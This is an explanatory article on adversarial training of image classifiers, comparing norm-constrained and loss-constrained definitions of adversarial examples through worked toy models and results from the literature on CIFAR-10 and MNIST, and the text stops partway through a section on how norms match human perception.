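# Norm constraints and loss constraints as definitions of an adversarial example in training

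## What are the two ways to define an adversarial example in training?

Adversarial training is a method of making a classifier more resistant to inputs deliberately altered to make it err. Such an input is called an adversarial example, and the change added to it is called a perturbation, written δ. Most of this research is on image classification, where a perturbation too faint for a person to notice can still turn a right answer into a wrong one. During adversarial training, an attack algorithm repeatedly perturbs the training images as the model changes, and the model learns from the perturbed images with their original labels.

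The procedure needs a rule for choosing the perturbation δ, since a large enough change will defeat any classifier. The usual rule is a norm constraint, which limits the size of δ to a threshold ε. Within that limit, the attack raises the classifier's loss as far as it can. A loss constraint instead sets a threshold ρ that the loss must reach, and training uses the smallest perturbation that reaches it.

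### Loss and size

A classifier receives an image as a list x of numbers between 0 and 1, with one number per pixel, or three if the image is in colour. It computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat these numbers as probabilities, as does most of the field. If zⱼ is the logit of class j, the probability of class j is pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ). The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability.

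Cross-entropy loss measures how badly the classifier did on an input whose correct class is y. It equals −log p_y, or equivalently −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Unlike an error, which either happens or does not, the loss varies by degree and has no upper limit. A probability of 0.9 on the correct class gives a loss of about 0.1, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.1 gives 2.3.

As a toy example, suppose that images have three grey pixels and there are two classes. The logit of class 1 is 50x₁ − 30x₂ + 20x₃ − 18, and the logit of class 2 is always 0. For the plain grey image (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), with class 1 as the correct label, the logit of class 1 is 2, its probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13.

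Researchers usually measure the size of a perturbation with an L-p norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any pixel value. The L-2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two norms can rank perturbations differently. For example, two perturbations of the grey image are (−8, 8, −8)/255 and (−12, 0, 0)/255. (The unit is 1/255 because digital images commonly store brightness as an integer from 0 to 255.) In the L-infinity norm their sizes are 8/255 and 12/255, so the first is smaller. In the L-2 norm their sizes are about 13.9/255 and 12/255, so the second is smaller. The set of all perturbations of size at most ε is called a norm ball, which for L-infinity has the shape of a cube.

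### Training as a min-max problem

The standard form of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, a paper that first circulated in 2017. Write f(x; θ) for the logits of a classifier with parameters θ, and ℓ for the loss. For n training examples the problem is

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ max { ℓ(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ) : ‖δᵢ‖ₚ ≤ ε }

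The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation with the highest loss for each image. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the perturbed images. This set-up is attractive because it has a definite goal. If the loss on an input is small even at the worst allowed perturbation, no allowed perturbation can fool the model on that input.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training relies on an approximation. The common choice is projected gradient descent, or PGD (here it climbs, since the attack wants a higher loss). For the L-infinity norm one step reads

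δ ← Π( δ + α · sign(∇ℓ) )

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at x + δ, α is the step size and Π is the projection back into the norm ball. The gradient gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss, and the step moves every pixel by α in that direction. The projection then clips any entry of δ that has left the range from −ε to ε. (An attack also has to keep the pixels themselves between 0 and 1.)

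In the toy case, suppose ε is 8/255, α is 2/255, and the attack has reached δ = (−7, 3, 0)/255. Raising the loss means lowering the first logit, so the signs of the step are minus, plus, minus. The step gives (−9, 5, −2)/255. The first entry is now outside the ball, and clipping gives (−8, 5, −2)/255. Three more steps bring δ to the corner (−8, 8, −8)/255, where this model's loss is the highest in the ball. Under an L-2 constraint, if δ is longer than ε, the projection shrinks it to length ε without changing its direction.

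PGD finds the true maximum in the toy model because the model is linear. With a neural network, it has no such guarantee and may stop at a local maximum. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimization, justifies updating θ with the gradient at the worst perturbation, but its conditions do not strictly hold for common networks or for approximate maximizers. Mądry and colleagues used this gradient anyway, and the loss on adversarial training examples fell steadily, so the method evidently works well enough.

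### How researchers measure the result

The recurring test dataset is CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 images held back for testing. The usual threat is an L-infinity perturbation of radius 8/255, which changes each colour value by at most 8 of the 255 steps. *Auto-ART* (2026) traces this benchmark to Mądry and colleagues, who trained their CIFAR-10 model with seven PGD steps of size 2/255.

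Natural accuracy is accuracy on unperturbed test images. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines robust accuracy as the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Computing it exactly is infeasible for realistic networks. An attack gives only an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed where this one failed. For example, the 2018 model had a natural accuracy of 87.3%, and its robust accuracy was 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD but 45.8% against 20.

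Weak attacks have made many defenses look more robust than they were. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attributed PGD's weakness partly to its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish when a model is very confident. Their AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and one that works without gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. They tested more than 50 published models, and AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but two. For 13 models, the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

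AutoAttack at 8/255 has since become the common test. On the RobustBench leaderboard, a model with ordinary training has 94.78% natural accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. The top entry, from 2024, has 93.68% natural and 73.71% robust accuracy. Both figures are well above the averages for 98 CIFAR-10 models, which *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports as 87.49% and 53.44%. Papers on new training methods still use this test, including *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026).

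Robust overfitting also matters for comparing the two rules. In adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often peaks and then falls while the model continues to improve on its training images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named this effect in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. In their CIFAR-10 run, error under a PGD attack at 8/255 fell to a low of 43.2% shortly after the first learning rate cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training.

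### From smallest perturbations to fixed radii

The search for the smallest harmful perturbation predates the min-max problem. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) minimized the L-2 size of the change to an image, requiring that the classifier assign a chosen wrong label and that the result still be a valid image. They also trained a small network for handwritten digits with a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples. Its error on ordinary test images was below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size with only a standard penalty on large weights. But each example required a separate, compute-intensive optimization, which made the approach impractical for training at scale.

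A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, fixed the size of the perturbation instead. Their fast gradient sign method takes a single step, δ = ε · sign(∇ℓ), so it needs little more computation than an ordinary gradient. They trained a network with equal weight on original and perturbed digits, and its error on such adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

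Smallest-perturbation attacks remained in use, mainly for testing models. The best-known are DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack, which has a parameter κ that sets how far the logit of the wrong class must exceed all the others. Carlini and Wagner set κ to zero for their main attacks, so any error was enough, but any higher value requires a confident error. In that respect κ resembles the later loss threshold ρ, though κ is measured in logits.

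In training, an adversarial example is usually defined as the input with the highest loss within a norm ball, meaning within a given distance of the original input. *Parseval Networks* (2017) already used this definition, and the paper by Mądry and colleagues made it the standard later that year. Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, still describe maximizing the loss within a norm ball as the standard approach.

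### The two definitions side by side

Both ways of looking at the problem appear together in the literature on testing. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, list two common measures of robustness, the worst loss within a given perturbation budget and the average distance to the nearest adversarial example. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, call the corresponding perturbations "constrained" and "optimized". A loss constraint keeps the search for the smallest perturbation but replaces the condition "the classifier errs" with "the loss is at least ρ". In symbols, for one training example (x, y):

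Norm constraint: δ = argmax { ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y) : ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε }

Loss constraint: δ = argmin { ‖δ‖ₚ : ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y) ≥ ρ }

A norm constraint sets the same size limit for every image and lets the loss vary, while a loss constraint requires the same loss for every image and lets the perturbation size vary. To see how much this can matter, we can add a second image of class 1, (0.56, 0.5, 0.5), to the toy classifier example. Its first logit is 5, so the model is more confident about it than about the plain grey image. The table shows the result of each constraint under the L-infinity norm, with ε = 8/255 and ρ = 1.

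| | Grey image (logit 2) | Second image (logit 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss without perturbation | 0.13 | 0.007 |
| Norm constraint: size of δ | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| Norm constraint: resulting loss | 1.42 | 0.14 |
| Loss constraint: size of δ | 6.5/255 | 14.1/255 |
| Loss constraint: resulting loss | 1 | 1 |

Under the norm constraint, the model misclassifies the grey image but gives the correct class a probability of 87% on the second image. Under the loss constraint, it misclassifies both, giving the correct class a probability of 37% on each, and the second image needs more than twice as much change as the grey one. The thresholds can also be chosen so that both constraints give the same perturbation for a given image, such as ε = 6.5/255 for the grey one.

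Under a loss constraint, if the loss on the original image is already ρ or more, the smallest sufficient perturbation is zero, and training uses the image unchanged. An attack under a norm constraint raises the loss further even on images that the model already gets wrong. The loss constraint also doesn't limit the size of δ, which can grow very large on an image that the model classifies easily. The method in *Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) therefore widens the search from radius zero until the loss reaches ρ or the radius reaches an upper limit, ε_max.

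Both thresholds restrict only the perturbation, so ρ is not a level that the model's loss should stay above. The outer minimization is the same under either rule, as Yu and colleagues point out for their own method. Training adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the perturbed image, whatever the size of the perturbation. The rules differ in what happens the next time that image is attacked. Under a norm constraint, the limit on the perturbation's size is unchanged, and if the model has become more robust, the attack can only reach a lower loss. Under a loss constraint, the attack needs a larger perturbation to reach ρ again against the more robust model.

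## When do the two constraints select the same perturbation?

For one input and one fixed model, a norm constraint and a loss constraint usually select the same perturbation if their thresholds correspond. Across a whole dataset, a single ε and a single ρ almost never correspond for every input. Two functions make this precise:

V(ε) = max { ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y) : ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε }

R(ρ) = min { ‖δ‖ₚ : ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y) ≥ ρ }

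V(ε) is the highest loss reachable within radius ε, and R(ρ) is the smallest radius at which loss ρ is reachable. Every input has its own V and R, and both change whenever training changes θ.

### One curve, read in two directions

R(ρ) ≤ ε exactly when V(ε) ≥ ρ, because both inequalities mean that some perturbation of size at most ε gives a loss of at least ρ. If R(ρ) ≤ ε, the smallest perturbation that reaches ρ lies inside the norm ball, so the highest loss in the ball is at least ρ. If V(ε) ≥ ρ, the highest-loss perturbation in the ball reaches ρ, so the smallest one that does so is no larger than ε. (This assumes that the loss varies continuously with the input, as it does for ordinary networks.)

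On a graph of V, with radius on the horizontal axis and loss on the vertical axis, a norm constraint fixes the radius and the curve gives the loss. A loss constraint does the reverse.

Take some ε and set ρ = V(ε). Suppose also that every radius smaller than ε gives a lower maximum loss. Then R(ρ) = ε, and the two constraints have the same solutions. The smallest perturbation that reaches ρ has size ε and loss V(ε), so it is also a highest-loss perturbation in the ball. Conversely, any highest-loss perturbation in the ball reaches ρ and can't be smaller than R(ρ), so it is also a smallest perturbation that reaches ρ. If several perturbations tie, all of them are solutions under both constraints, though two algorithms may return different ones.

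*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018), which introduced max-margin adversarial training, proves a lemma that relates the two problems. If ρ is reachable and no lower than the loss on the original input, then V(R(ρ)) = ρ. Suppose instead that the ball of radius R(ρ) contained a perturbation with a loss above ρ. Shrinking that perturbation gradually to zero would bring the loss down to its original value, so the loss would equal ρ at some size below R(ρ), which contradicts the definition of R. In the other direction, starting from ε, the lemma gives only R(V(ε)) ≤ ε.

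The same relationship is familiar in optimization theory. *Variational properties of value functions* (2012) contains an inverse function theorem for pairs of problems that swap objective and constraint. The theorem does not require convexity, which matters here because a neural network's loss is generally neither convex nor concave in its input.

### Flat stretches and unreachable losses

V never falls as ε grows, but it can stay level. Suppose the smallest perturbation that reaches a loss of 1.2 has size 5/255, and exceeding 1.2 takes a perturbation larger than 9/255. Then V(8/255) = 1.2 but R(1.2) = 5/255. If only one perturbation within 8/255 reaches 1.2, both constraints select it, although it is smaller than the norm constraint allows. If many perturbations between 5/255 and 8/255 reach 1.2, the norm constraint can select any of them, but the loss constraint selects only the smallest,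 and no value of ρ would select the larger ones. *A perturbation view of level-set methods for convex optimization* (2020) gives a one-variable example in which the inverse relationship fails because the solution does not reach the limit.

Some losses make V flat. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, V jumps to 1 at the input's margin (the size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error) and stays there. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, point out that the usual ε is well above the margin of many images. For those images, the norm-constrained problem with this loss can have infinitely many solutions, which may alter very different sets of pixels. There can also be more than one smallest successful perturbation, but they all have the same size.

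Cross-entropy is less prone to this because it keeps rising after the classifier errs. However, Liang and colleagues clipped it at ln 10, about 2.3, in their CIFAR-10 attacks. With ten classes, a probability below one tenth on the correct class guarantees an error, so a higher loss adds nothing for testing. Clipping made their solver much faster but also made V flat above that level.

A loss threshold may also be impossible to reach. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, but pixel values do, so V has an upper bound for each input. In an extreme case, a model gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 for every image. Its loss is always 2.3, and no perturbation can raise it to 2.5. The loss constraint then has no solution, while the norm constraint has one for every ε. If the perturbation's norm is capped, as with the ε_max of Yu and colleagues, the loss constraint in effect becomes a norm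 constraint with radius ε_max for that input.

### Two inputs under the same thresholds

A binary logistic model shows why agreement on each input does not carry over to a dataset. Let s be the signed score, meaning the logit of the correct class minus that of the other class. The loss is log(1 + exp(−s)). Suppose that s is a linear function of the pixels and that the absolute values of its weights add up to 50, so the weight vector has an L1 norm of 50. An L-infinity perturbation of size ε can then lower s by at most 50ε, by moving every pixel by ε in the harmful direction. Ignoring the limits on pixel values,

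V(ε) = log(1 + exp(50ε − s))

R(ρ) = (s + log(exp(ρ) − 1)) / 50

The formula for R applies when ρ is at least the original loss. The table compares an input that scores 3 with one that scores 0.5.

| | Score 3 | Score 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss without perturbation | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| Highest loss at ε = 8/255 | 0.21 | 1.36 |
| Smallest radius for ρ = ln 2 | 15.3/255 | 2.6/255 |
| Smallest radius for ρ = 0.214 | 8/255 | 0 |
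| Smallest radius for ρ = 1.364 | 20.75/255 | 8/255 |

In a two-class model, the classes are equally likely when the loss is ln 2, so the radii for ρ = ln 2 are the two margins. In the last two rows, ρ is set to match ε = 8/255 on one input at a time. A ρ of 0.214 reproduces the norm constraint on the confident input but leaves the other unchanged, since its loss is already higher. A ρ of 1.364 reproduces it on the less confident input but requires a radius of 20.75/255 on the confident one. Whenever ρ is high enough to require a change to both inputs, their radii differ by 12.75/255, so no single ρ can reproduce the norm constraint on both.

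The choice of constraint also affects how much each input counts in training. The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the score is proportional to the probability the model assigns to the wrong class. At ε = 8/255, this probability is 0.19 for the confident input and 0.74 for the less confident one, which therefore has nearly four times as much weight. At ρ = ln 2, the probability is 0.5 for both, so they have equal weight.

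In principle, using a separate ρ for each input could reproduce norm-constrained training exactly, provided V is strictly increasing at ε. But training would have to recalculate these thresholds after every update. If an update raises the first score from 3 to 4 without changing the L1 norm of the weights, the smallest radius for ρ = 0.214 rises from 8/255 to 13.1/255. Rescaling the logits also changes the correspondence between ρ and ε, without changing any of the model's answers.

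### The first-order formula

A neural network has no such exact formula, but its gradient gives an approximation. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, replace the function under attack with its linear approximation at the original input. A perturbation of L-p size ε can change a linear function by at most ε times the dual norm of its gradient, which is the L-q norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The dual of L-infinity is L-1, the sum of the absolute values, and L-2 is its own dual. For the loss ℓ, this gives

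V(ε) ≈ ℓ(x) + ε ‖∇ℓ(x)‖_q

R(ρ) ≈ (ρ − ℓ(x)) / ‖∇ℓ(x)‖_q

The radius is the required change in loss divided by the dual norm of the gradient. Balda and colleagues worked with the gap between the score of the predicted class and that of its nearest rival, where the required change is the gap itself. They found that, to first order, the norm-constrained solution and the smallest successful perturbation point in the same direction and differ only in length. For the L-infinity norm, this is the direction given by the fast gradient sign method, applied to whichever function is under attack.

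The accuracy of the approximation depends on which function is linearized. In the logistic model the score is linear, so applying the formula to the score gives the correct margins, 15.3/255 for the confident input and 2.6/255 for the other. Applying it to the cross-entropy, with ρ = ln 2, gives 69/255 for the confident input, more than four times the true value, and 3.0/255 for the other. Cross-entropy is nearly flat where the model is confident and gets steeper as the score falls, so extrapolating from the slope at a confident input overestimates the radius. In a deep network the logits are not linear either, and the best direction can change with distance.

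### Replacing the threshold with a penalty

A third formulation has no threshold at all. It maximizes the loss minus a penalty on size:

max over δ of ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y) − λ‖δ‖ₚ

Here λ is the penalty per unit of size. The highest loss achievable within radius ε is V(ε), so the problem is to choose the ε that maximizes V(ε) − λε. Graphically, this means lowering a straight line of slope λ until it first touches the graph of V.

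Such a line can touch V only where V meets its concave envelope, the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below V, like a string pulled tight over the graph. No value of λ selects a point where V lies below this envelope, but a norm constraint can select it by setting ε directly.

In the logistic model, V is convex in ε, so if the radius is capped at 32/255, the envelope is a straight line between the two ends of the graph. For the input with a score of 3, the penalty form selects no perturbation if λ is above about 26 and the full 32/255 if λ is lower, so no λ selects 8/255. For the input with a score of 0.5, the switch comes at about 42. With λ = 30, therefore, the confident input gets no perturbation and the less confident one gets the largest possible, which is the reverse of the pattern under a loss constraint.

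The problem goes away if the loss is −s until the classifier errs and constant after that. V then rises with slope 50 up to the margin and is flat beyond it, so V is concave. Any λ between 0 and 50 selects the margin, so the penalty form gives 15.3/255 and 2.6/255, the same values as the loss constraint with ρ = ln 2.

Researchers on inverse problems, who reconstruct causes from noisy measurements, have long called the three formulations Ivanov regularization (a limit on size), Morozov regularization (a limit on the misfit to the data) and Tikhonov regularization (a penalty). *Necessary conditions for variational regularization schemes* (2012) gives an example in which the constrained problems have unique solutions that need not solve the penalized problem for any weight. When the problems are convex, such solutions generally do solve the penalized problem for some weight. *On convergence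 and convergence rates for Ivanov and Morozov regularization* (2018) gives another counterexample and does not rely on the equivalence, because it can fail in nonconvex problems. An attack maximizes a loss instead of minimizing a misfit, so the corresponding condition would be that the loss is concave in the perturbation, which is not generally true of neural networks.

### Training with a fixed penalty

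Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, trained classifiers with the penalty form and tested them on attacks absent from training. They penalized the L-2 norm and used a loss based on the gap between logits instead of cross-entropy. Their attack starts from random noise and takes five gradient steps, during which the penalty weight rises from 10% to 63% of its nominal value and the step size falls to 16% of its initial value. They scale each gradient so that its largest entry is 1, so the steps can change each pixel value by at most about 2.4 times the initial step size. The perturbation therefore stays bounded even where the exact penalty problem would let it grow without limit.

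In measurements on CIFAR-10, the perturbations were larger on images the model classified correctly with more confidence, and close to zero on images it confidently misclassified. A loss constraint has a similar effect.

They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 and tuned the competing methods to reach similar natural accuracy. The seven unseen tests were colour shifts, small spatial distortions, elastic warping, a JPEG-based attack, Gaussian noise, blur and an attack that alters only a few pixels. The closest competitor, perceptual adversarial training, also uses a penalty, but on a distance computed from the internal layers of a pretrained network.

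| Training method | Natural accuracy | L-infinity attack, 8/255 | L-2 attack, radius 1.0 | Mean over unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-2 penalty | 80.43% | 48.12% | 54.17% | 55.37% |
| Perceptual adversarial training | 80.31% | 43.19% | 46.19% | 49.44% |
| L-2 norm constraint | 78.59% | 45.60% | 51.48% | 47.72% |
| L-infinity norm constraint | 79.98% | 53.41% | 38.45% | 40.84% |

The penalty method had the highest mean accuracy on the unseen attacks, but came first on only two of the seven. Against the standard L-infinity attack, it was about five percentage points worse than training directly against that attack. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class set of larger photographs, its mean accuracy over eight unseen attacks was 40.51%, versus 37.35% for perceptual adversarial training.

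It is less clear that the penalty itself caused the improvement, because the method also differs from ordinary training in its loss, gradient scaling and step schedule. Azizmalayeri and Rohban tested one component separately by giving norm-constrained training a smaller radius on images the model was likely to get wrong. This raised the mean on unseen attacks from 47.72% to 48.56% for L-2 and from 40.84% to 44.52% for L-infinity. For L-2, varying the radius therefore accounts for little of the gap.

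In their theoretical explanation, λ limits how fast the loss can grow with radius. If the penalty form selects a perturbation of size ε*, then V(ε) ≤ V(ε*) + λ(ε − ε*) for every ε, because V never rises above the line of slope λ that touches it at ε*. An unfamiliar attack with a slightly larger L-2 size can therefore raise the loss only slightly. This holds only if the training attack finds the true maximum, which five gradient steps may not do, and the bound guarantees little for attacks that make large L-2 changes.

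They also estimated the slope of the adversarial loss with respect to ε for seven CIFAR-10 models. Their own model had the lowest average slope, 0.38, which fits the explanation. But the L-infinity model had the next lowest, 0.63, and its accuracy on unseen attacks was the second worst of the seven. The model from max-margin adversarial training had the highest slope, 1.65, and was more accurate on those attacks than the L-infinity model. So the slope does not explain the ranking of the other methods.

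Azizmalayeri and Rohban used the same penalty schedule for all images. Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for a separate weight for each image, which brings it closer to a loss constraint but takes much longer. In a small comparison on three CIFAR-10 classes, a model trained with that attack lost accuracy faster than the other models as the L-2 radius grew.

### Approximate attacks

The exact correspondence between V and R assumes that an attack finds the true maximum or minimum, which practical attacks on neural networks cannot guarantee. The loss an attack reaches within radius ε is only a lower bound on V(ε), and the radius at which a search reaches ρ is only an upper bound on R(ρ), so approximate attacks tend to underestimate V and overestimate R.

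One way to estimate R is to run a norm-constrained attack repeatedly with different radii. Dong and colleagues use binary search to find the smallest ε at which an attack succeeds, and the same procedure works for a loss threshold. Starting with a range from 0 to 32/255, the search first tries 16/255, then continues in the lower half if the attack reaches ρ and in the upper half if it does not. Five attacks narrow the range to a width of 1/255. However, a single failed attack can make the search overestimate R. If a perturbation of size 10/255 would reach ρ but PGD misses it at 16/255, the search considers only larger radii from then on.

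Liang and colleagues measured how well approximate solutions to the two problems match. For a set of CIFAR-10 images, they estimated the smallest radius that causes an error, then ran norm-constrained attacks at 0.8 and 1.2 times that radius. With exact solutions, robust accuracy would be 100% at the smaller radius and 0% at the larger. Under the L-1.5 norm it was 98.33% and 13%, and under the L-8 norm it was 93.33% and 1%. Errors at the smaller radius mean some of the estimated radii were too large. At the larger radius, accuracy was above 0% because the norm-constrained attack sometimes missed an error that the other search had found.

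The choice of algorithm also matters. On 88 CIFAR-10 images, Liang and colleagues compared their own solver with the smallest-perturbation attack in AutoAttack. Under the L-infinity norm, both found an average radius of 0.0298, or 7.6/255, but the differences on individual images had a standard deviation of about 1.8/255. Under the L-1 norm, the average radius was 12.02 for their solver and 13.92 for the AutoAttack component. AutoAttack's default limit on the number of steps often stopped its attacks before they found their best solution.

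Attacks during training are usually weaker still, since practitioners stop them early to save time. Under a norm constraint, stopping early gives a perturbation within the allowed size but with a lower loss than the worst case. Under a loss constraint, it can give a perturbation that is larger than necessary or whose loss does not reach ρ. Methods that turn the loss constraint into a penalty also do not guarantee that the perturbation meets the original constraint.

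## What does a fixed norm threshold assume?

Adversarial training penalizes a model for changing its answer anywhere in the norm ball. Even with an attack that always finds the worst perturbation, this makes sense only if the right answer stays the same throughout the ball. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, explain why researchers came to limit perturbations by size. In the broadest definition, an adversarial example is any input designed to make a model answer wrongly, and the right answer is whatever people would say. Nobody can ask people about every perturbed image, so researchers settled for small perturbations, which presumably don't change the right answer.

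A fixed ε therefore rests on four assumptions:

- No perturbation within ε changes the true label.
- The norm ranks perturbations roughly as people would.
- The same radius suits every input.
- Someone can choose that radius before training.

These assumptions can fail separately. Even if the norm matched human vision perfectly, a single radius could be too large for an ambiguous photograph and too small for a clear one. A loss constraint doesn't need a common radius, but it still measures the size of a perturbation with the norm and trains on the original label, so it has the same problem if the norm is misleading or the perturbation changes the correct label.

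### Overlapping balls and class separation

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, argued that no model can satisfy the usual constraints, because balls around images of different classes overlap. For example, some images within 8/255 of a CIFAR-10 training photograph of a bird look like deer, so a model that answers "bird" throughout the ball will misclassify those deer if it is later tested on them. Another photograph, of a deer, is far from any other class and could withstand a much larger perturbation. They blamed the poor natural accuracy of adversarially trained models on using the same radius for every image. In their CIFAR-10 runs, a ResNet-18 had 94.21% natural accuracy after ordinary training and 83.20% after adversarial training at 8/255.

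In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart the classes are by finding, for each image, the nearest training image with a different label. Two L-infinity balls of radius ε overlap only if their centres are at most 2ε apart, which is 16/255 for the usual CIFAR-10 radius. The table gives the smallest L-infinity distance between training images with different labels in MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and a subset of ImageNet, excluding a few duplicates and very noisy images.

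| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes | Radius at which balls meet | Usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.005 |

The closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are 0.212 apart, or 54/255, so the balls around them do not meet until the radius reaches 27/255. On all four datasets, the smallest distance between a test image and a training image of another class was somewhat larger than the smallest distance between two training images of different classes.

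Yang and colleagues also proved that if all classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust within radius r. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. An image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. Moving it by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from the rest, so the classifier still gives it the same label. Yang and colleagues point out that the theorem concerns every image a class could produce, whereas the measurements cover only the images in the datasets.

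Their training results also suggest that a network can meet most of the constraints on its training images. Under a ten-step PGD attack at 0.031, their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model had about 93% accuracy on training images but only 43.51% on test images, so the main difficulty was generalization. Dropout, a common remedy for overfitting, raised the robust accuracy of a variant called TRADES from 48.58% to 52.32% but did not help standard adversarial training.

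The distances disprove the claim that balls around the images in CIFAR-10 overlap at 8/255. They do not rule out the deer images near the bird, which Balaji and colleagues say are not in the training set. Whether such images exist depends on what people see in them, so it cannot be determined from distances between photographs. The L-infinity distance is especially uninformative because it measures only the largest difference in any pixel value. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) therefore measures class separation in L-2, noting that the L-infinity distance between two examples is nearly always close to 1.

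### Perturbations that change the label

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether a perturbation inside a norm ball can change what people see. For each of 100 MNIST test digits, they searched for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to construct a perturbation inside the ball. One of the team also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that kept the changes inside the ball. Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of them unmodified. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the evaluators chose the same new label.

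| L-infinity perturbation | Digits whose label changed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Radius 0.3, by algorithm | 21% |
| Radius 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| Radius 0.4, by algorithm | 37% |
| Radius 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The closest MNIST training images of different digits are 0.737 apart, so balls of radius 0.3 around them do not overlap. Yet a perturbation within that radius could turn about a fifth of the digits into another digit. Separation between the images in a dataset therefore does not guarantee that a perturbation preserves the label.

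This undermines some robustness guarantees. One published model came with a proof that, for at least 87% of test digits, no perturbation within 0.4 could change its correct answer. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even when people would label the altered digit differently. On the 100 digits that the algorithm had altered at that radius, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-altered digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

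Adversarial training made this kind of error more common. Among the digits altered at radius 0.3 that people relabelled, an undefended network agreed with the new label on 33%, and a model adversarially trained at radius 0.3 agreed on none. These samples are small, but Tramèr and colleagues also trained models at radii from 0 to 0.4 and found that agreement with people fell as the radius grew. A model trained at only 0.2 already did worse than an undefended one on digits altered by 0.3 or more.

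MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and the radii are large, so the result might not carry over to photographs at 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied that case in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, using their own model, which set a record for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the time. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions of these images, and the three people then classified the originals. Human accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked versions. If people classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

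Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four raters classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most raters gave the same wrong answer as the model. The other invalid images showed no clear object. Excluding all the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

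These numbers are rough. The three people knew the dataset and belonged to the research team. The model's natural accuracy is 93.68%, so it misclassifies about 630 of the 2,629 images without any perturbation, and some of those are probably hard for people too. On the other hand, the attack was designed to fool the model, so it may have missed perturbations within 8/255 that would have changed a human answer. The evidence suggests that the label usually stays correct at 8/255, but that exceptions are common enough to affect the benchmark.

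The exceptions matter more as models improve. An attack on an ordinary network typically adds what looks like faint noise, whereas an attack on a robust one tends to add features of another class. Once a model resists the noise, the highest-loss perturbations left in the ball are more likely to mislead people too. Attacks used in training can also produce such perturbations. In one example from Bartoldson and colleagues, ten PGD steps turned a picture of a horse into something between a horse and a dog, and training would still have used the label "horse".

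### What the norm measures and what people notice

Tramèr and colleagues illustrate how norms can fail to match human vision with two alterations of a photograph of a goldfinch. One replaces the bird with a pineapple, and the other adds random noise that is hard to see. Both alterations have an L-2 size of 19, so any L-2 threshold allows both or excludes both.

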